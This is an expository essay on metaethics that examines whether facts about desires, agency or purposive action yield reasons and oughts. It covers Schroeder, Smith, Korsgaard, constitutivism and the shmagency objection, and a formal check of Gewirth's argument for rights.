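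Street accepts the conclusion and tries to make it less shocking. Cruel people in real life also want love, admiration or safety, and these desires may give them reasons to change. A being whose every attitude supports torture would be more like an alien than like any human tyrant, and less obviously mistaken, though we would still have every reason to stop it. These differences show that intuitions about real tyrants are a poor guide to this case. But they are not yet a reason to give up the view that the victims' pain counts against torturing them, whoever is doing it.

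Ventham replies that moral principles can be objective even if they apply only to creatures with moral desires. She points out that we decide in a similar way which creatures have obligations at all. Most people do have moral desires, and we can criticise the rest in other ways. The comparison with animals supports her less than it may seem to, because a tiger and Caligula both lack moral desires, but only the tiger is also unable to understand moral considerations.

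Schroeder originally hoped to show that almost any desire could explain a moral reason. In *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (Schroeder 2010), he retreats to the view that moral reasons need only be explained by some desire that every *moral* agent has. He notes that young children and some animals act for reasons but may have no moral ones. He suggests that moral agents are social and want to be esteemed, loved or at least not despised, so they have reason to live up to one another's legitimate expectations. On this view, a Caligula who wanted none of this would not be a moral agent. Schroeder is sceptical that this could be the full explanation, with good reason, since the victim's suffering seems to matter regardless of anyone's approval.

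### Counting grass and eating a car

The theory also seems to imply that there are reasons where most people see none. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. According to the theory, if he wants to count them, he has a reason to. Schroeder's example is stranger because it needs only an ordinary desire. You want to be healthy, your body needs iron, and your car contains iron, so the theory seems to imply that you have a reason to eat your car.

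Schroeder accepts that there is such a reason but thinks its weight is negligible. He says we feel that there is no reason at all because calling something a reason suggests that it is weighty, the same point he made against Parfit. That is a fair answer about the car, because you also have strong desires not to break your teeth or lose your transport. It does not work for the man who counts grass if he wants to do that more than anything else.

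How we should judge his case depends on how much weight a desire gives to a reason. The simplest answer, which Schroeder calls proportionalism, is that a reason's weight increases with the strength of the desire behind it and with how well the action promotes what the agent desires. Desire-based theories are accused of yielding too many reasons and too few. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, argues that these objections seem persuasive because we assume such theories must include proportionalism. Without it, a reason could be much weaker or stronger than the desire behind it.

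If proportionalism is true, the weight of Ana's reason to smoke rises and falls with her craving, and when the craving is strong, smoking may be what she has most reason to do. Schroeder instead holds that a reason's weight is the weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and that what is correct depends on further reasons that anyone deliberating would share. On this view, even an intense craving could give Ana little reason to smoke.

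Schroeder's account needs to give all deliberators some shared reasons without giving them too many. To explain shared moral reasons, he counts an action as promoting a desire even if it helps only slightly. But if that standard is too lax, everyone will have a reason to do everything, and no reason will outweigh any other. Schroeder calls this "the fundamental tension in the project" and admits that he does not know whether he can resolve it. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013) argues that his account of weight has a vacuity problem and that the technical remedies are not simple. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* argues that someone who believes in desire-based reasons should keep proportionalism, because it is intuitive and Schroeder has neither found a serious problem with it nor offered anything better. Until someone settles this, we can't tell whether Ana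 ought to stop just from the claim that desires give reasons.

### What would an ideal version of the agent want?

Many defenders of desire-based theories try to avoid the odd verdicts by idealising, so that a person's reasons come from what she would want if she were well informed and her desires were coherent. Sobel (2005), who defends a desire-based theory, argues in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* that something like this is necessary because, if adopting an end automatically gave Ana a reason to pursue it, every decision about ends would justify itself.

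David Enoch has asked why a desire-based theorist is entitled to appeal to informed desires. We trust a thermometer more in good conditions because there is a temperature for it to get right. If desires create reasons instead of detecting them, it is unclear why informed desires should have more authority than uninformed ones. Sobel answers in later work that a desire is for something, and that information shows us what that thing is really like. The man with the petrol bottle wants gin, so correcting his mistake respects his desire and does not replace it with someone else's.

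We also need to say how a person's ideal self bears on what the actual person has reason to do. A perfectly rational Ana, free of cravings, might keep a packet of cigarettes in a drawer for guests. The actual Ana, who has cravings, would be unwise to copy her. The philosopher Michael Smith therefore proposes an "advice model", on which Ana has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances, with her actual weaknesses. That self would presumably tell her to throw the packet away. Railton's Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie in the same way.

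Kelley, in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, gives a thin account of what makes the adviser ideal, which is meant to contain no normative terms. An agent ought to do something if and only if she would choose it after considering enough facts that no further ones would change her choice. Kelley leaves it possible for any consistent desire to survive this process. Caligula's desire to torture may therefore survive, since he already knows exactly how his victims feel and tortures them for that reason. Parfit's agony example also still applies, because Parfit stipulates that ideal deliberation has made no difference.

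We could require an ideal adviser to care equally about every day of the week, or to give weight to other people's pain. That would remove the odd verdicts, but only by building the norms we wanted to derive into the ideal. Wallace and Kiesewetter make the same point about excluding objectionable desires that survive full information. Anyone who excludes them has abandoned the view that an agent's own dispositions are the only basis for criticising her ends.

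Smith takes a middle position. He argues that a fully rational person would revise her desires to make them more coherent and unified, and that all fully rational people would then want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they would not, he thinks there are no reasons at all. His view would answer the objection about Caligula, but only if coherence is understood in a way that makes Caligula's single-minded cruelty incoherent. Smith's critics, including Sobel, also doubt that rational people who started with different desires would converge.

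According to Strandberg, accounts of this kind misidentify what justifies a desire. If it is rational for Ana to want to stop smoking, that is because stopping is a necessary means to something she wants, and a principle of rationality supports wanting the means. The imagined deliberation is only a way she might acquire the desire, and whether she ever goes through it does not affect whether the desire is rational.

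Strandberg infers that a principle could make a desire rational for someone even if deliberation would not lead them to it. He offers "treat similar cases alike" as a model. Suppose Ben needs medical treatment to avoid pain, so it is rational for him to want it. Strandberg suggests that it is then rational for Caligula to want Ben to have the treatment, because Ben's desire has the same rational support as Caligula's desires for the means to his own ends. Caligula would not acquire this desire by deliberating, but the principle would still support it.

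Strandberg is right that the principle provides the justification. The important question is then which principles are norms of reason, and a list of Caligula's desires can't answer it. An egoist will deny that his own desires and Ben's are similar cases. Strandberg replies that the difference between two people is irrelevant to rationality as such, but he only outlines the principle and does not fully defend it. Sobel's thinner ideal is closer to the original idea that reasons come from what an agent cares about. Anyone who adopts it must also accept that agents who care about strange or terrible things have reasons to pursue them.

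### From what Ana wants to what is good for her

So far, "interest" has meant what an agent wants now, or would want now with better information. Line 4 is arguably more plausible if "interest" means what is good for the agent over a whole life. The table compares the reasons that each reading implies.

| Case | Informed present desires | The agent's good over a whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie and the party | to go | to go, if he will enjoy it |
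| Future agony that someone doesn't mind in advance | none to avoid it | to avoid it |
| Severe operation on Tuesday or mild one on Wednesday | to choose Tuesday | to choose Wednesday, if he will suffer on Tuesday |
| Caligula | to torture | to torture, if that is good for him |
| Ana, if she stopped caring about her old age | none to protect it | to stop smoking |

Reading "interest" as welfare gives the expected verdicts about agony and Tuesdays, though it gives Caligula no reason to spare his victims. It also gives Ana a reason that remains when she stops caring about her old age. But the instrumental principle does not support that reason, because it concerns only the means to ends she already has, and in the last row her old age is not among them. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, explain that for Williams, someone has reason to give the distant future as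 much weight as the near future only if she happens to have a prudential psychology.

Thomas Nagel disagreed in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that prudence does not depend on a present desire about the future. If Ana will have a reason at seventy to be able to climb the stairs, she has a reason now to protect her lungs. He thought that anyone who denies this fails to see the present as just one time among others in a single life. If Nagel is right, we can complete Ventham's reply about agony, because the desire that someone will have during the agony gives her a reason beforehand. But his principle that future reasons give us present ones is an addition to the rule about means.

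Parfit thought that prudence of this kind can be attacked from two sides. Someone who asks "Why should I give weight to desires that are not mine?" can equally ask "Why should I give weight to desires that I do not have now?" Wallace and Kiesewetter argue, conversely, that once we say it does not matter *when* a desire occurs, we need to explain why it matters *whose* it is. Ana can naturally answer that the woman of seventy will be her and a stranger will not. But this assumes that being the same person matters in this way, which no fact about means and ends establishes.

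### Korsgaard on the egoist's principle

Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that economists and philosophers confuse two principles when they equate rationality with pursuing one's own greatest satisfaction, as they often do. The egoistic principle requires a person to maximise the satisfaction of her own desires and interests. The instrumental principle does not require her to seek that maximum, or to prefer it to a particular thing she wants when the two conflict.

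An egoist might reply that maximum satisfaction is not a further end, because it is made up of ends the person already has. Korsgaard answers that maximum satisfaction need not include satisfying every desire. If Ana's greatest overall satisfaction requires her never to smoke again, we still need to explain why she should leave her desire for a cigarette unsatisfied. Mill's argument has the same weakness when it moves from each person's happiness to everyone's.

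Another reply is that people only *really* want what is consistent with their happiness. For example, someone who mistakes white vinegar for vodka does not really want to drink it. But a heroin addict knows what heroin is and wants it anyway, just as Ana wants her cigarette. And if people really wanted only what made them happy, nobody could knowingly violate the egoistic principle. The principle would be pointless, because it would only require people to do what they really wanted to do already.

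Korsgaard also warns that the word "interests" is "dangerous". Saying that Ana has an interest in stopping may mean only that she has a certain desire, or it may mean that reason favours her stopping over her other options. If "interest" has the second meaning in the five-line argument, line 4 is trivial, and line 2 implies that reason favours whatever an agent's behaviour tends towards, a claim that an argument from plain facts cannot assume.

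Korsgaard concludes that prudence can be a rule of reason only if it is a rule in its own right. For example, you may be tempted to skip the dentist because you fear the drill. If your desire to avoid toothache is enough to get you there, you don't need the rule. If it isn't, the thought that going is better for you overall has to be able to move you. Kant held that the thought of duty can move people in the same way. Egoism therefore loses its supposed advantage over morality, which was that it needs only ordinary desires. An egoist can still insist that a person's good simply is the largest set of her desires that can be satisfied together. Korsgaard calls this position logically unassailable but dogmatic.

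She finds it reasonable for people to consider how pursuing one project affects their others. But those projects may include a friend's welfare or a political cause, so weighing them is not especially egoistic. Counting only desires about oneself does not solve the problem, because a remorseful man may want himself to suffer, which is hardly a desire for his own good. The meaning of "satisfaction" is also unclear. A painter who wants her work to hang in the Metropolitan Museum of Art gets what she wants if the museum hangs it, even if she never finds out and feels no pleasure.

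Ana may still have a reason to protect her future. Most people would accept that she does, and more confidently than they would accept that every desire gives a reason. But the premise that her future good gives her a reason now is itself normative, and it needs support that her present desires may not provide. Korsgaard looks for principles that anyone must follow in order to will anything at all. She thinks the instrumental principle may be one of them, but finds it "not even remotely plausible" that the egoistic principle is.

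## Do aims that every agent must have create oughts for every agent?

As Kant noted, a hypothetical imperative stops applying to a person who gives up the aim it serves. But suppose Ana could not give up a certain aim without ceasing to be an agent. Advice about how to achieve it would apply to her whatever else she cared about, and to every other agent as well. The condition "if you want to" would exclude no one who could act on the advice.

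An aim is constitutive if anything must have it in order to count as an agent or as acting. Chess is the usual comparison. On a common view, nobody is playing chess unless she is trying to checkmate her opponent, so a father who lets his small daughter win is not really playing. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch 2011) describes constitutivism as a family of attempts to ground normativity in norms, motives or aims that are constitutive of action and agency. If one of these attempts succeeds, the five-line argument does not need lines 1 and 2, since we could know that Ana has the aim without watching what she does.

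### From hearts to agents

The strategy goes back to Aristotle, who looked for the human good in the function of a human being. Michael Smith (2018) revives it in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, starting with the example of hearts. The function of a heart is to keep enough blood moving through the body, and once we know this, we can rank hearts by how well they do it. A doctor whose patient has aching limbs and cold hands may wonder why the patient's heart is not doing what it is supposed to do. "Supposed to" here reflects only the heart's place in the ranking, which we can state in purely descriptive terms. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a kind "goodness-fixing" if understanding it allows us to rank its members from best to worst.

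Smith infers that there is no general gap between "is" and "ought". He is right if every "supposed to" counts as an ought. But facts can already establish end-relative oughts, and the standard for hearts looks like another case of these. It has no authority of its own. We can rank thumbscrews by how much pain they cause as easily as we rank hearts, and nobody concludes that there really ought to be good thumbscrews. Smith therefore needs a goodness-fixing kind that people cannot help belonging to, with a standard that bears on what they have reason to do. He argues that "agent" is such a kind:

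1. You wonder whether you know anything. Wondering is a kind of thinking, and thoughts need a thinker, so you exist.
2. You wanted to find out whether you knew anything, and you satisfied that desire by thinking. So you are able to gain knowledge of your world and to satisfy your desires in it. Anything with these two abilities is an agent.
3. Agents have these abilities to different degrees, so we can rank agents as we rank hearts, from the ideal agent down to things that are barely agents at all.
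4. What an agent has reason to do is what her ideal counterpart would want her to do.

Smith adds that nothing can act without some instrumental rationality. He imagines an actor who wants to shake on stage because her character is nervous. Her desire and her belief about how to play the part unnerve her so badly that she shakes uncontrollably. She has not acted, even though her desire and belief caused the movement she wanted. If her shaking had been an action, she would have wrung her hands instead if she had believed that was the way to look nervous. Someone whose movements respond like this to her desires and beliefs is fitting means to ends, at least on a small scale.

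Smith takes his ideal from what an agent is, so he avoids the complaint that philosophers choose their ideal adviser to get the verdicts they want. But steps 3 and 4 each add something to the facts in the first two steps. For step 3, Smith has to explain why knowledge and the satisfaction of desire set the standard, since thinkers can also make mistakes and nobody ranks them higher for making more. He could answer that a mistake is a failure to know, whereas knowledge is not a failure at anything. Step 4 is harder to defend, because it identifies reasons with facts about what an ideal counterpart would want, and a ranking of agents does not establish that identity.

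An example from Smith's *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* helps show what these oughts require. Someone wants to be healthy more than he wants pleasant experiences, but he gets carried away by the smell of a delicious, unhealthy dish and eats it. He satisfies one of his desires, but fails to satisfy them in proportion to their strength. If Ana wants to see her grandchildren more than she wants to smoke, she fails in the same way when she lights a cigarette, and her ideal counterpart would want her to stop.

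That ought still depends on what Ana wants. The standards Smith lists are accurate beliefs, a proper response to evidence, instrumental rationality and self-control, and none of them favours one ultimate desire over another. Reason permits people either to want a certain flavour of ice cream or not to. Smith says that if all rational agents should want something, some further standard must require it. He admits that the oughts he has derived are "quite modest" and leave open whether anyone has reason to do what morality requires. He believes that every ideal agent would care about moral ends, but he leaves the argument for another occasion. Without that argument, Gibbard's Caligula could come near the top of the ranking.

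### Life as the ultimate end

The novelist Ayn Rand (1964) proposed a more specific end, survival. In her essay "The Objectivist Ethics", she defines a value as something that one acts to gain or keep. She argues that only a thing that faces an alternative can have values, and that the fundamental alternative, which only living things face, is between existing and not existing. She asks readers to imagine a robot that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. She argues that it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. Rand concludes that the ultimate value for any living thing is its own life. She writes, "The fact that a living entity is, determines what it ought to do."

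The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) objects that the example of the indestructible robot shows only that an indestructible thing has no values. Real robots can break down, so they might have values without being alive. In a 1971 article on Rand's argument, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why even the indestructible robot could not read her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find the arguments convincing and act on its values. A defender of Rand can reply that nothing would be at stake for the robot, so its movements would have effects but no goals. This reply assumes that achieving a goal must affect the life of whoever has it. But Ana may have the goal that her grandchildren do well after she dies, even though achieving it cannot affect her life.

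Even if only living things have values, it does not follow that they should value life most. Nobody can recover without first being ill, but that does not make illness valuable. Rand's associate Nathaniel Branden argued that people contradict themselves if they act without taking life as their standard, because only the living can act. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, replies that acting commits a person at most to valuing life to some extent. A hedonist can value life passionately, since the dead have no pleasures, and still hold that pleasure is the ultimate value.

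Irfan Khawaja defends Rand by comparing the choice to live with the principle that nothing can both be and not be the case, which people rely on even when they argue against it. The comparison fails for the reason Moen gave against Branden. Someone who pursues another ultimate end relies on being alive, but not on life being the ultimate end.

Nozick asked why someone who chooses to live should not have a different ultimate end, such as the greatest happiness of the greatest number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rand's only available answer is that any other end, if consistently pursued, leads to death. But someone devoted to the general happiness has good reason to stay healthy so that she can keep being useful, and she may well outlive Ana.

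Survival is also an end that people can give up. Rand wrote elsewhere that nobody has to live, and that living is a person's "basic act of choice". David Kelley, a follower of Rand's philosophy, likewise says in *Choosing Life* (2010) that life is a value because one chooses to live. Rand's oughts are then hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the resulting dilemma. If people ought to choose to live, the argument starts from an ought, not a fact. If the choice is not a moral one, and morality is only a means to survival, then a suicide bomber does no wrong in killing innocent people.

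### The human form of life

People can choose to die but cannot change their species. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot argued that we evaluate living things by how members of their species live. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt is defective, however well it does for itself. Human beings depend on each other's help and need to trust each other's word, so according to Foot, a person nobody can trust is defective in the same sense.

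Smith objects that we know we are human beings only through observation. We could then know Foot's oughts only through observation too, whereas Smith thinks we can know the relevant oughts just by thinking. This objection will not persuade anyone who expects to learn from biology or medicine what people ought to do. The philosopher John McDowell had already raised a more serious difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires the ability to reason. The wolf can agree that wolves need to hunt in packs and still ask why it should join in.

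Foot offers a possible answer. She held that there is no standard of rationality separate from human goodness, so recognising such needs as reasons is part of what it is for a human being to reason well. If she is right, a person who admits that human beings need to trust each other but sees no reason to keep his word is reasoning badly. But facts about how human beings live can establish this only in combination with a normative claim about what good reasoning is.

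### Aims built into action

Other constitutivists look for the unavoidable aim in action itself. David Velleman holds that anyone who acts for reasons is trying to make sense to himself. In one of his examples, a man walking up Fifth Avenue realises he has no idea what he is doing there and stops until he can remember. As Clark explains, Velleman wants to show first how practical reason can be objective, and then how it supports morality.

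Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) starts from the idea that an action must come from the whole person and not just from an impulse within her. If Ana's hand moved towards the packet by reflex, she would not have acted. By choosing on a principle, a person makes herself the single author of what she does. Korsgaard argues that nobody can do this without following both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative. If she is right, Kantian morality follows from the nature of action.

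In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Paul Katsafanas draws on Nietzsche to argue that when people act, they aim, among other things, to meet and overcome resistance. This is plausible of a mountaineer, who would take the cable car if he only wanted to be at the summit. It is less obvious of someone who sits down because her feet hurt. The three philosophers also disagree about what the aim of action is, which is some reason to doubt that every agent must have it.

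### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006) granted for the sake of argument that all agents share some such aim and that a standard for their actions follows from it. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) quotes a passage in which Enoch imagines a sceptic who replies, "But why should I be an agent?" The sceptic is perfectly happy to be a "shmagent", a nonagent who is very similar to agents but lacks the aim. He performs "shmactions", which are very similar to actions but also lack the aim.

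Enoch's argument relies on a comparison with games, which Silverstein sets out in *The Shmagency Question* (2015). If the hall catches fire while Fischer is playing chess, moving his queen may still be the correct move. But that affects what he should do only if he has a reason to go on playing, and the rules of chess cannot supply that reason. Enoch argues that the standard for agents likewise matters only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that this reason cannot come from the standard itself. Constitutivists hoped to establish claims about reasons that hold unconditionally. If Enoch is right, they have established only conditional ones, such as "if Ana has a reason to be an agent, she has a reason to make sense to herself".

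Looking for a broader activity with a constitutive aim would not help either. Ferrero imagines "uberagency", an enterprise that includes both agents and shmagents. A sceptic could ask why he should take part in it, and could ask the same about any broader enterprise.

### Can anyone stand outside agency?

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It is broader than any other activity, since playing chess, giving it up and taking up draughts are all things that agents do. It is also closed under reflection. Nobody can stop being an agent while considering whether to be one, because only agents weigh reasons for and against doing things, whereas a chess player can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worth her time. A sceptic who asks for a reason is therefore already an agent. A genuine shmagent might happen to make the same sounds, but it would not be asking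 for a reason and so would pose no challenge.

Silverstein agrees that agency is special but thinks it is a mistake to call it inescapable. He argues that people escape it whenever they fall asleep, and that they can escape it deliberately by taking a pill. They have to act to take the pill, but Silverstein also has to do something in his office to leave it, and that doesn't make his office inescapable.

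Silverstein's own defence depends on who is asking the sceptic's question. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, as when she wonders whether to take a nap or throw herself on a grenade to save her comrades. The standard for agents can settle such questions, and it keeps its authority even when it favours ceasing to be an agent. If all action aimed at pleasure, a patient might serve that aim best by accepting a general anaesthetic. But a nonagent cannot do anything for a reason, so Silverstein concludes that it cannot have a reason to become an agent. For example, it makes no sense to tell a sleeping person that she has a reason to wake up.

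Enoch also described a participant who admits he cannot leave the game but plays it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Ferrero answers that a person can pretend to play chess, even at gunpoint, without really playing it, whereas pretending to be an agent is already a way of acting. This shows that the protester is an agent, but not that his protest is mistaken. Ferrero says that his argument disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. He compares it to arguments against scepticism about the external world, which, according to Barry Stroud, cannot establish how things are from what we must believe.

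Enoch made a similar point in 2011. According to Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), he held that inferring "You should φ" from "You inescapably φ" is no better than inferring it from "You actually φ", where φ stands for any action. If Ana could not help pursuing nicotine, that would not show that she ought to have it.

Enoch also denied that the sceptic has to be a real person with a position to defend. He imagined a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be defeating herself, but anyone who sees nothing wrong with writing papers still has to answer her argument. In the same way, constitutivists must explain why the aim of action matters, even if no one can consistently question it from outside agency.

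Leffler thinks that Ferrero's argument survives these replies because it is meant only to block the question asked from outside, and constitutivists may use something else to explain why the aim gives agents reasons. That is a fair defence, but they still need the explanation. Silverstein offers one when he suggests that for something to be a reason *just is* for it to be suitably related to the constitutive aim of action, and he notes that Enoch leaves room for an explanation of this kind. On this account, the aim's authority rests on an identity, and Moore's question applies to that identity. Ana can be sure that some course of action would make the most sense to her and still wonder whether she ought to take it.

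Leffler also objects that a shmagent might be sophisticated enough to have practical reasons. This is a bigger problem for some theories than for others. If an agent is simply anything that acts for reasons, a shmagent by definition does not act for reasons. But if an agent must also seek resistance to overcome, we can easily imagine a being that lacks this aim and still weighs one consideration against another. Silverstein would say that such a being is no more like an agent than a game without a board or pieces is like chess. That follows if the constitutivist's theory of action is correct, but Enoch accepted such theories only for the sake of argument.

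### How can anyone act badly?

Ferrero also mentions the worry that constitutivism may leave room only for perfect agents. If nothing counts as an action unless it meets the standard for actions, Ana could never act badly, because whenever she fell short of the standard she would not have acted at all.

Part of the answer is that an agent can have an aim and fail to achieve it. A chess player who tries to win and blunders is still playing chess. Agents can likewise misjudge what would serve the aim of action. Misjudgment does not explain Ana's case, since she lights her cigarette knowing exactly what it will do to her.

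Constitutivists therefore say that agency comes in degrees. Korsgaard compares actions with houses. A house is for shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad one, but it is still a house. Smith gives a more exact account of the degrees. John wants to get stronger, and he lifts weights because he believes that this will work. Suppose he had also had a weaker desire for knowledge, and had been just as confident that reading would satisfy it. If he is fairly rational, he would still have lifted weights, but if he is less rational, he might have picked up a book. In both cases he actually lifts weights, so he has at least the small amount of instrumental rationality that any action needs. How much more he has depends on what he would have done if he had also wanted knowledge.

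Ana also has that minimum. She knows where the packet is and how to light a cigarette, and she uses these means to reach her end. She acts, but less well than an agent who gave her stronger desire its full weight.

This account makes bad action possible, but it weakens the reply to Enoch. Ana only has to meet the minimum to be an agent, and she meets it by smoking. She can fall short of the ideal for the rest of her life and still be an agent. When she asks why she should come closer to the ideal, nobody can dismiss her question as coming from outside agency. Silverstein would say that the standard for agents answers every question an agent can ask about her reasons. But Ana is asking why that standard should be the ideal when the minimum is enough to make her an agent.

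### How much do these oughts require?

Constitutivists argue more convincingly that their standards apply to every agent than that every agent has a reason to meet them. Anyone who acts uses some means to pursue some end, so we can judge every agent by how well they do this, whatever they want. But a standard can apply to people regardless of what they want and still give them no reason to meet it, as Foot said of etiquette. People find it harder to be indifferent to a standard when they have the aim it is based on than when it merely applies to them, but having the aim does not settle whether it is worth having.

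The proposals also differ in how much they require. The table shows what each end implies for Ana, assuming it gives her reasons.

| End | Can a person be without it? | What it implies about smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Her own survival | yes, if she chooses to die | she ought to stop |
| Living well as a human being | she may not pursue it, but the standard still applies | she probably ought to stop, since illness interferes with most of what people need to do |
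| Making sense to herself | not while acting, according to Velleman | depends on how she understands herself |
| Being the unified author of what she does | not while acting, according to Korsgaard | she ought to act on a principle that she can accept as a whole person |
| Overcoming resistance | not while acting, according to Katsafanas | counts in favour of stopping, because stopping is hard |
| Knowing her world and satisfying her desires | not while she is an agent | she ought to stop if she wants to see her grandchildren more than she wants to smoke |

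The aim of survival most clearly supports quitting smoking, but Ana can give up that aim. The aims of action are supposed to be unavoidable, but several of them do little to settle whether she should smoke. If one such aim is to make sense to oneself, a woman who has always thought of herself as a smoker may best achieve it by smoking. The aim of overcoming resistance supports quitting, but it also supports robbing a well-guarded bank. For reasons like these, some critics, including Kieran Setiya, argue that the constitutive features of agency are too thin to yield substantive norms.

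Korsgaard's theory would require much more, since she argues that only someone who follows the categorical imperative is fully unified. Caligula is a difficult case for her, because all his attitudes support torture and he seems as unified as anyone could be. She can answer, following Plato's account of the tyrant, that such a man is ruled by an obsession and does not rule himself. But Caligula approves of his obsession and pursues it intelligently. To deny that he governs himself, Korsgaard needs a standard of self-government that excludes some ends even when a person holds them wholeheartedly. She also has to show that nobody could act without being subject to that standard.

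## Does acting for a purpose commit an agent to the rights of others?

Caligula cannot torture anyone unless he is alive and free to act. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that this need commits even a Caligula to respecting the lives and freedom of other people. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he started from what all agents need, whatever their aims are. The agent reasons as follows:

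1. I act for some purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to pursue E or any other purpose.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. So every agent who acts for purposes has the same right.

"Good" in line 2 means worth pursuing by the agent's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who in this sense considers stealing people's possessions good. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food, as well as whatever maintains or expands a person's ability to act, such as honest treatment, education and income.

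Gewirth derived his supreme moral principle, the Principle of Generic Consistency, from line 6. The principle is that people should respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect as well as their own. He thought it requires help as well as restraint when people cannot secure these goods for themselves and the helper would lose nothing comparable.

### The agent's own standpoint

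Each line of Gewirth's argument is meant to hold from the agent's own standpoint, as if it began with "I must accept, because I am an agent, that …". An observer can follow the argument without agreeing that torture is good. Gewirth tried to "derive" rights by arguing that no agent, including Caligula, can reject any line without contradicting something he accepts by acting. He did not try to prove that Caligula has a right to freedom from the fact that he needs it.

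Gewirth believed this method escapes Hume's law because it starts from value judgements that agents themselves make. But the method also limits the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the argument shows only that all rational agents must *hold* that all agents have rights. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, because in his view a rational agent's duties are just the ones that reason justifies him in accepting. That principle is open to doubt, because a belief that someone cannot consistently give up might still be false. Still, it would be remarkable if Caligula could not consistently deny his victims' rights.

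### What a computer-checked proof needs

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote the argument out in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a conclusion only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules of logic. They represented the agent's standpoint using the philosopher David Kaplan's logic of words like "I". The sentence "I am the one speaking" is true whoever says it, although it is about a different person each time. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call something necessarily good for an agent if "this is good for her" is likewise true from every standpoint.

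The table puts their assumptions in ordinary words.

| Assumption | Origin |
|---|---|
| If someone acts on a purpose, it is good for them | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for someone, whatever they need for it is good for them | Gewirth |
| If something possible is necessarily good for someone, there is an obligation to bring it about | added |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
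| Anyone might have freedom and well-being, and anyone might lack them | added |
| Anyone who is a purposive agent from one standpoint is one from every standpoint | added |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | added, but close to Gewirth's own words |
| Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is not possible in the situations actually open | added |

In the sense used here, Ana has a right to freedom and well-being if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her having them.

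The proof first shows that freedom and well-being are necessarily good for Ana. The third assumption, which I will call the obligation axiom, then implies that it ought to be the case that she has them. It therefore ought to be possible for her to have them, so it ought to be the case that nobody interferes, which by definition means that she has a right to them.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. A companion program, Nitpick, found a model with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the assumptions are true. So the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and the assumptions do not contradict each other. Neither program can check whether the assumptions are true, or whether they express what Gewirth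 meant.

### The obligation axiom

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the obligation axiom because the proof did not work without it, and they describe it as the weakest such premise they could find. It is the only assumption in the table that derives an obligation from a premise that does not already contain one. One meaning they report for "P is good for A" is that A is motivated to achieve P. On that reading, the axiom derives what ought to happen from what necessarily motivates an agent. It is a bridge premise, like line 4 of the five-line argument.

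The exact formula is also much stronger than this description of it. Under the formula, for *every* possible state of affairs, there is an obligation to bring it about given that it is necessarily good for someone. In the logic they use, an obligation can hold under a condition only if the condition is true in some possible situation. But if something is good from every standpoint in one situation, it is good from every standpoint in all of them. The axiom therefore implies that every possible state of affairs is necessarily good for everyone, so anything that might or might not happen is obligatory, including both that Ana is free and that she is not. Nitpick could still find a model because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

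The checked proof relies on this defect. It shows that Ana has some good purpose by using the obligation axiom rather than the fact that she acts for a purpose. The same steps would therefore prove that an individual who never acted for a purpose has rights.

We can repair the axiom by applying it only to things that *are* necessarily good for someone. The conclusion still follows, but the proof then has to use Ana's agency. If she is a purposive agent from every standpoint, she has some good purpose from every standpoint, and freedom and well-being are good for her because she needs them for that purpose. So the defect does not defeat Gewirth's argument, but the repaired axiom is still a bridge premise.

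A further difficulty is that the axiom's "ought" can be read in two ways. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the axiom expresses an instrumental obligation, which suggests that Ana ought to secure her own freedom. But the "ought" in their formula is not tied to any agent, so the formula means that Ana's being free is how things ought to be. Anyone who accepts that will readily agree that nobody ought to interfere with her. However, an agent who merely needs his own freedom has not obviously accepted that his being free is how things ought to be, and Gewirth's critics have concentrated on this point.

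### From "I must have freedom" to "you ought not to take it"

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends the step from line 4 to line 5 by contradiction. If Caligula denies that other people ought to refrain from interfering with his freedom, he must accept that they may interfere. He must then accept that it is permissible for him not to have freedom, which contradicts line 4, "I must have freedom".

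The philosopher Martin Golding objected that the "must" in line 4 is not normative. We can say that a fire must have oxygen to burn and add, without contradiction, that someone may smother it. Gewirth answers that the agent is endorsing his own freedom as well as reporting a causal fact, and so is demanding that others leave it alone. This makes the contradiction more plausible, but line 4 then goes beyond what line 3 supports. Caligula can want his freedom, and fight for it, without judging what other people may do.

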